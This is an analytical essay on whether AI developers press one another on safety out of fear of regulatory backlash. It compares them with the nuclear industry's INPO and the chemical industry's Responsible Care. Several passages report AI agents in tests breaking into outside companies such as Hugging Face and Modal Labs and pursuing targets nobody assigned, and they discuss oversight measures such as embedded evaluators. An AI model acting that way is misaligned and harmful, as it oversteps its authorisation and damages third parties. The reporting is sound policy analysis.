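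For fear of shared regulation to make competitors police each other, the government's threat to regulate must be credible and must depend on how the industry behaves. INPO's criticism carried weight partly because the NRC could revoke a licence, and Trout cites the view that a standing threat of stricter rules helps keep such self-regulation going. If companies think the government will never act, B is close to zero. B is also close to zero if they think strict rules will come whether or not anyone has an accident, because taking care will not prevent the rules. A president who calls alarm over AI a "hoax" weakens the motive to police rivals, and so would a Congress determined to legislate at the first opportunity.

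### Cheaper ways to deal with a backlash

Even a company that fears a backlash may gain more from lobbying than from making rivals safer. In the example with 10 percent risks, the chance of at least one accident among the five companies is 41 percent, so each expects to lose $4.1 billion to the backlash. A lobbying campaign that made the rules after an accident 10 percent milder would be worth about $410 million to each company, more than twice what it would gain from the safety precaution. Lobbying also requires nothing from rivals except perhaps a contribution. If it succeeds, it lowers B, which gives every company less reason to be careful.

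Fear of regulation can also make companies hurry. A company keeps the profits it makes before the rules arrive, and governments often exempt products already on sale. If a company expects a clampdown next year, each month of extra testing may lose it a month of sales for good. Start-ups that depend on investors have a further reason to hurry. Trout describes an economic model in which companies take less care when poor sales are more likely to bankrupt them than an accident is, and he thinks many AI start-ups are in this position.

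Some companies might benefit from the rules. If a licensing law cost an established developer $1 billion to obey but kept out newcomers who would have taken $3 billion of its profits, the developer would come out $2 billion ahead, and its B would be negative. The same law could ruin a small competitor that gives its models away. So companies may disagree about whether a backlash would be a disaster, and the established ones could have the least reason to put pressure on others, even though they are best placed to do it. The executive in Russell's anecdote would also have a negative B.

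### Signs that the fear is real

If fear of a shared backlash is changing how AI companies treat each other, it should leave traces that talk alone would not.

| What to look at | If the fear is real | If it is mostly talk |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Companies press the rival most likely to have an accident | They criticise the rival that is taking their customers |
| Help for competitors | They give away safety tools and warnings, even to weak rivals | They keep useful methods to themselves or sell them |
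| Inspection | They let a common body examine them and accept its findings | They sign principles that nobody checks |
| Penalties | They give up business to punish a careless company | They never impose a penalty that costs them anything |
| Timing | Pressure rises and falls with the chance that an accident would bring new rules | Warnings appear when a bill is up for a vote and then stop |
| Lobbying | They support rules that bind themselves as well as their rivals | They cite the danger of bad rules mainly to oppose new ones |
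| A rival's accident | They help to contain it and find the cause | They advertise their own record |

Most of these signs have other explanations. A company may share safety tools because its employees care about the public, or because its customers and insurers demand it. A fear of human extinction like Hubinger's would also be enough reason to press rivals. Timing and the choice of target are better tests. If companies fear regulation, they should worry most about accidents that would anger voters, and their worry should fade when governments lose interest. Fear of the accidents themselves shouldn't depend on voters' anger or governments' interest.

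Even a real fear of backlash does not always make anyone safer, because companies can protect a shared reputation by hiding what went wrong. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear plant owners, who did not want more bad publicity, pressed the two sides to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

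## Did fear of regulation make nuclear and chemical companies police each other?

The nuclear companies that wanted the Three Mile Island lawsuit settled quietly had already agreed to open their plants to one another. In December 1979, about nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects the country's commercial reactors. After the far deadlier 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, chemical companies took almost five years to adopt a joint programme, Responsible Care, which let each company assess its own performance.

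INPO's founding chairman said the Three Mile Island accident had made executives see that an event at any American nuclear plant would affect all the others. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," he said. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) takes the quote from the political scientist Joseph Rees, who titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Investors also treated the companies as a group, and electric utility shares as a whole fell after the accident. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the industry became better organised to "head off more onerous government action".

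Fear of regulation was not the only possible motive. The accident had destroyed a reactor that was only a few months old, and any utility could imagine the same loss. Even an executive who cared only about his own plant had reason to want experienced outsiders to inspect it.

### How INPO works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, observes control room work, maintenance and radiation protection, then reports its findings to the company's chief executive in person. In the 1980s INPO graded plants from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run company has to face peers whose businesses that company is putting at risk.

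Poor grades can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together, insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums, Trout explains. As a last resort, INPO can turn to the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that by 2000 INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a company to the NRC.

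### Peach Bottom

INPO used all of these pressures on Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for itself and three other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's directors. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. Supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff, and plant managers thought head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then sent a special letter because management had reacted so defensively to the results.

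In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Pate met the two executives privately and complained that the company had not trained its operators on similar mistakes made at other plants. The NRC was pressing the company too. Its review that June also found managers defensive, and in November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern. INPO's inspectors saw some improvement that autumn and raised the grade to 4.

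On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned this from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the control room more professional, and they went to the NRC after telling the company's managers had no effect. Pate's summary of INPO's earlier visits mentions poor discipline among the operators but not sleeping. The company's internal interviews later produced accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

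INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-member industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August Pate told a committee of directors that the company's recovery plan might well win the NRC's approval, but that the improvements would probably not last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. In October two executives from other utilities joined an INPO team that examined head office itself. The chief executive asked the team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its interviews until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

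In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at head office, and he urged the board to hold those responsible accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO got the company's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter shows a more open method, since Pate told the company to hand over the information itself. Austin did so on 29 January, adding that the company believed the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and the chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA). The co-owners sued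 in July. The NRC approved a restart in April 1989, after a shutdown that a company spokesman said had cost $300 million.

At Peach Bottom, peer pressure added to the regulator's power but could not replace it. INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric in private for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down, with little effect. While the reactors were running, the chief executive could tolerate a bad grade and the disapproval of his peers. He was in a much weaker position once the plant was closed, the company was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity, and his insurer, co-owners and regulator were all about to read INPO's verdict.

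The public saw little of this at the time. Pennsylvania's governor spent months trying to persuade the company to share records on the plant, and in September 1988 his administration ordered the company and INPO to release them.

### How much of the improvement is INPO's?

American reactors have run far better since INPO's founding. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, though there have been close calls. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

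Rees regards INPO as a surprising success, and Trout calls it unusually effective. But every American utility with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government was also tightening its own supervision in the same years. The NRC imposed new rules and, according to The Nation, hired 146 inspectors after the accident and more as its budget grew. Utilities were also learning to run large reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and they closed some of their worst plants. From the 1990s, deregulated electricity markets rewarded companies for keeping their reactors running.

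The greatest gains in output came in the 1990s, when Congress was pressing the NRC to go easier on the industry and the agency's fines and citations fell markedly. These gains do not necessarily show that peer pressure through INPO mattered more than the regulator, because lighter enforcement also meant fewer forced shutdowns, and a company can run a reactor on more days of the year without making it any safer. The Nation argues that the industry's safety culture had decayed, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists' count of 14 "near-misses" at American plants in 2010.

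Utilities may have founded INPO to avoid heavy regulation, but they still faced it at first. A 1995 economic study estimated that stricter safety regulation after Three Mile Island eliminated more than 90 percent of the expected profits from continuing to run existing plants. The rules might have been even stricter without INPO, but there is no way to know what the NRC would have done.

### Responsible Care

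On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical executives concluded, as the utilities had in 1979, that an accident at one company could hurt the others. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, said this was true even for a company with the best record in the world. The public did not distinguish much between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, unsafe or unable to control themselves.

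The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no numerical targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

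| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | Teams that include other utilities' staff | The company itself |
| Who sees the result | Fellow chief executives, the insurer and, if necessary, the NRC | The trade association |
| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment, higher premiums and trouble with its regulator | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory |
| Members | Every utility with a reactor | About 180 companies, with most of the industry's output |

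By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was competition law, which often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

King and Lenox tested whether this gentler method worked and found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which larger American factories report their releases of listed chemicals. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that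 polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members.

They suspected free-riding, in which a company that polluted heavily could join, enjoy the programme's good name and change little, because outsiders could not check. Cunningham (1994), an Australian study in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. Critics who telephoned chemical companies for *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) reported that over 75 percent did not answer seven basic questions about the chemicals at their plants.

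The finding has limits. Members were supposed to help their suppliers and customers improve, and if they did, non-members would also have become cleaner, narrowing the gap between the groups. The finding is also about pollution, while the public's fear after Bhopal was of accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. The association later made the programme stricter. In 2002, answering the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an association official said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

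Responsible Care did not prevent regulation either. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how the association's members were drafting the program while Congress debated changes to the Clean Air Act, and how Congress eventually required companies to take many of the same steps to prevent chemical accidents.

### What rivals' share prices show

Barnett and King asked whether the programme at least reduced the harm that one company's accident did to others. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, discarded minor or unclear cases, and kept 92 that injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they measured how much the share prices of companies with chemical operations (735 in all) differed over the next five days from what market movements would predict.

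The companies that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average, and considerably more if an employee died. Their rivals lost more after Bhopal than before it, so investors started to treat one company's accident as worse news for the rest. After Responsible Care began, rivals' losses shrank. The programme also seemed to reduce the harm that accidents at member companies did to the wider industry.

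Bhopal was fading from memory by the 1990s, and new federal rules were arriving, so the programme may not deserve all the credit for the change over time. If it deserves some, King and Lenox's result would mean that Responsible Care protected companies from one another's accidents without making members reduce pollution any faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that publicity could have provided this protection. Members held thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions on advertising, and people who already know something about a plant's dangers may be less alarmed by an accident. Joint lobbying could have had a similar effect, and either would have left members with less reason to make one another safer.

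### Has the fear ever worked before a disaster?

INPO and Responsible Care both came after a disaster. American utilities did not set up an inspection body after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Barnett and King note that a sudden crisis often brings competitors together, although they also mention hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development before it could spoil the view. Those owners could see what they stood to lose and whether their competitors were building.

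There is better evidence that the threat of regulation can make companies clean up their own plants. Around 1990, American companies were reducing their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, though no law yet required it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) proposed that the companies were trying to keep people from demanding a law. Campaigning for regulation takes time and money, so a partial cleanup can be enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. The economists compared states, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was, and found that releases fell faster where membership was higher.

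That could have other causes, since people who join conservation groups may also complain to local managers or sue. The companies also reported their releases publicly only because of a law Congress passed in response to Bhopal. The study concerns companies' own pollution, not pressure on rivals. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, similarly found that after prominent environmental lawsuits, other companies in the same industry reduced their chemical releases, apparently at some cost to their profits. But those companies were responding to a rival's trouble, not trying to prevent it.

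The best candidate for joint restraint before a disaster comes from biology. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 but passed none.

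Fear of outside control played some part in this. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists about lawsuits, and some attendees thought politicians would write the rules if scientists did not. But Berg's committee had asked for the pause because it was worried about the experiments themselves.

Scientists were also easier to restrain than companies. The pause lasted only about seven months, hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique, and most American researchers depended on funding from the NIH, which could withdraw grants from anyone who broke its rules. It did so after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, though many said they would follow them. Asilomar is evidence that a small group can hold back together before an accident, but not that competitors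 will do so out of fear of regulation.

### Copying INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, was one of two academics who proposed in 2026 that AI developers copy the nuclear industry. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times that September that the big AI companies would have to build an oversight consortium themselves. Victor sits on the independent advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but is not an employee, so he knows the institute well and may be inclined to think well of it. He values it mainly as a way for companies to learn about new risks, which he distinguishes from imposing binding rules and penalties. He expects few AI companies to lend out their best engineers or risk their trade secrets, so he thinks the consortium should hire its own experts. He suggests starting with a few large companies in the United States.

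In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, who studies organisational disasters, suggests that AI developers evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree not to build certain capabilities and let independent auditors check compliance. The state would act as "background enforcer". He accepts that such a scheme could turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms.

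Like the utilities of 1979, AI developers are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and there are fewer of them to organise. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state regulators approved, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. Chemical companies did compete, and the programme they created, Responsible Care, had no outside inspectors. AI companies compete at least as fiercely, so if nobody forced them to do more, they would be more likely to build something like Responsible Care than what the utilities built.

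Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. Nuclear inspectors can agree that reactor operators should be awake, but AI researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a powerful model is safe. Victor himself warns that review by people who lack this knowledge can be worse than no review. INPO had to read a company's private interview records to understand Peach Bottom. A similar body for AI would need to see unreleased models and internal incident reports, which developers guard closely.

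AI also lacks an equivalent of the NRC. Victor thinks that industries regulate themselves mainly because they fear disaster and stricter government rules, and that Washington can no longer intervene credibly in AI. The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 show that the government can still act overnight. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could know whether a good safety record would have spared it. An AI company with a high grade from its rivals could not yet count on the lower premiums and reduced trouble from regulators that a utility with a high INPO grade could expect.

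## Have AI developers pressed each other on safety, and for what reasons?

AI developers have no common inspectors like INPO's, but they have pressed one another on safety in looser ways. Researchers at two labs have publicly criticised a third, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei made a promise that Sam Altman repeated the same day. No lab threatened to penalise another in any of these cases.

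The argument about backlash depends on the reasons people gave for pressing other developers on safety. Here, a reason counts as fear of catastrophe if the speaker pointed to harm that AI itself could do, and as fear of backlash if the speaker pointed to what angry voters or governments might do to the whole industry in response. The other two categories are commercial rivalry and pressure from a company's own staff or recruits. These labels classify only the reasons people stated, which may not be their real ones.

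### Grok 4's missing safety report

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, dangers and testing. Just before the release, an older version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI and other labs had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about their risk assessments.

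Two researchers at rival labs criticized xAI on X. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its conduct "completely irresponsible" and said "it's not about competition". He objected that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" made emotional dependence worse. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called Grok's release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible* that Marks acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI but said they at least did something to test their models and write up the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

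Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves, and their employers gave up nothing when they posted. Still, xAI changed its behaviour. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about five weeks after the complaints, and the company published a risk management framework at about the same time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. The framework's main safeguard against a model that works against its makers was a rule that the model should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which in the author's view has almost nothing to do with catastrophe.

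The two researchers may not deserve much credit even for that. xAI had published a draft of the framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for finishing it. At the end of July it said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. California's legislature was also debating a transparency bill, which became law that September, and xAI (2025) wrote in its next framework, dated 30 December, that it complied with that law. Public criticism, the European code and the pending California law all pushed the company in the same direction within a few weeks.

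### Testing each other's models and sharing warnings

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. Each lab relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other lab's researchers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help a simulated user do harm. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

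Both companies presented the exercise as a way to catch problems that a developer's own tests miss. It took researchers' time and caused some embarrassment, since each company let a competitor publish faults in a product it was selling. A lab that did badly faced no penalty. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, says the two labs tested one another's models before release, when a rival's warning could still change what reaches the public, but the models in the August 2025 exercise, at least, were already on sale.

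The labs also have a standing channel for warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members send or whether anyone acts on them. In 2025 the Forum did not include any Chinese developer or xAI, the lab that Barak and Marks were worried about.

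The heaviest penalty to follow one developer's complaint about another came from the government. In June 2026, Amazon reported the Fable jailbreak to the Trump administration, whose response kept Anthropic's model offline for 19 days. Amazon competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, so rivalry is a poor explanation for the complaint. The episode shows that a complaint has far more force when a government acts on it.

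### The lost pledge and the leaked memo

In late February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing any model it did not know how to make safe, whatever its competitors were doing. As Goldman describes the revision, Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own solely because it did not know how to make a model safe. The old promise had demanded more of Anthropic than criticizing a rival would, and it put pressure on other labs by example, since a lab prepared to stop alone is in a good position to ask others to stop. Anthropic dropped it because it saw no point in restraining itself while others went ahead, which is how a company would reason if it believed it was in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

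That same week Amodei attacked OpenAI in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which leaked in early March. OpenAI had announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for failing to reach a similar one. Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies". Altman had recently called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and the two men had refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit in India.

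The memo concerned safety because the dispute was over limits on military use, but it was hardly an attempt to make OpenAI safer. Amodei was writing to his own employees and asked nothing of his rival. The two companies were also competing for the same customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then about $25 billion, and Anthropic's was about $19 billion, nearly three times its level at the end of 2025. Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from two leaders who plainly disliked each other.

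### A bad report and a joint letter

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the index's panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic ranked first with a C+. xAI, which had published its model card only after its rivals complained, fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade.

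The institute has long wanted much stricter control of AI, and its seven reviewers included people who share that view, such as Stuart Russell. Their grades also depend largely on what companies publish. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, replied that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to inspect and adapt. But the finding about the pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. If fear of a common backlash made the labs hold each other to their promises, a rival should have objected when labs dropped these commitments, but the main objections came from outside the companies.

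On 28 July, employees of rival labs jointly published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition on slowing AI development. The signers included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. They said they worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Leo Gao, an OpenAI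 employee who signed, compared this to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His comparison describes the danger itself, whereas people who talk about Three Mile Island are describing the political aftermath.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also proposed a standards body for frontier AI that July. In principle, such a body would ease the free-riding problem because its members would share the work of checking on one another. Like the petition, such a proposal requires little of a lab until it becomes binding.

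### How quickly did the labs warn each other?

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how quickly warnings reach other labs. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement without help from OpenAI, then told the public on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on 20 July. It announced this the next day and said its agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Other labs therefore knew by 21 July at the latest, ten days after the attack began, that a competitor's test had gone badly wrong.

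Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, more than three months after the first incident in April. In both this case and OpenAI's, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI published the facts within a day of having them. Labs could spread warnings faster by watching their own tests more closely, and no agreement among the companies can replace that.

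### Amodei's offer and Altman's answer

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, came closer than any of these episodes to peer pressure with consequences. In it, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Anthropic made this commitment alone, and Amodei called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

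Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. Both reasons concerned catastrophe, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also declined to use the incident against OpenAI, writing that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure and that every lab should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". Krafcik of Waymo, by contrast, had used Uber's fatal crash against Uber.

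Altman agreed the same day on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators with similar access. Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Nvidia and Meta rejected a slowdown. Nvidia's position is easy to explain, since a faster race would use more of the chips it sells. Meta's is more surprising because its chief scientist had signed the July petition, and it suggests that pressure from senior staff does not always decide what a company does.

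Observers suggested other motives for Amodei's offer. It came a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when two serving employees publicly took his side. Fortune (2026) reported that they were Marks, who had criticised xAI the year before, and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the essay, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. These explanations can all be true, and none of them requires a fear of regulation.

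### Are the evaluators in place?

By early December both companies had given outsiders access, on different terms. Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those.

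Anthropic's other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was at an early stage and already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business ties to the lab they assess.

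METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up its competitors by revealing confidential details. That may be a sound safety reason, because a faster rival adds to the danger, but a company would also want to hide such details from competitors for commercial reasons. Anthropic had acknowledged both concerns in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said that some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

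OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding good results.

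Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

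OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One was Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors were good choices doing valuable work that nobody had forced on OpenAI, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had justified the programme by its commitments under the White House accord and had not mentioned the promise.

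### The reasons people gave

| Episode | Who pressed whom | Cost to those pressing | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI | Almost none | Catastrophe, and lesser harm to users | A model card and a weak framework, perhaps for other reasons |
| Joint tests, August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other | Staff time and some embarrassment | Catastrophe | No known change |
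| Frontier Model Forum, from 2025 | Members warn one another | Staff time | Catastrophe | Confidential |
| Leaked memo, early 2026 | Amodei criticised OpenAI to his own staff | Embarrassment when it leaked | Commercial rivalry, mixed with a dispute over military use | Amodei asked for no change |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of rival labs appealed to Washington | Little | Catastrophe | Signatories did not ask labs to slow down |
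| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic challenged other frontier developers | Opening its systems to outsiders | Catastrophe | OpenAI followed on narrower terms |

None of the reasons in the table is fear of backlash. Barak and Marks complained about what Grok might do and about xAI's failure to publish its safety tests, but neither argued that Grok would lead to new laws affecting OpenAI or Anthropic. Altman came a little closer to that argument when he said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", but he was talking about models growing more powerful.

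Government pressure is most visible in OpenAI's November programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, citing the company's statement that the assessments would support its commitments under the White House accord. California had also just sued OpenAI over what it called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This pressure concerned OpenAI's own conduct, so the programme is not an example of one developer policing another. It does offer some support for the idea that governments can make labs accept inspection, since OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the accord.

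In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described in November how labs influence each other without government involvement. He wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he said, almost always become much more interested in the practice. He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

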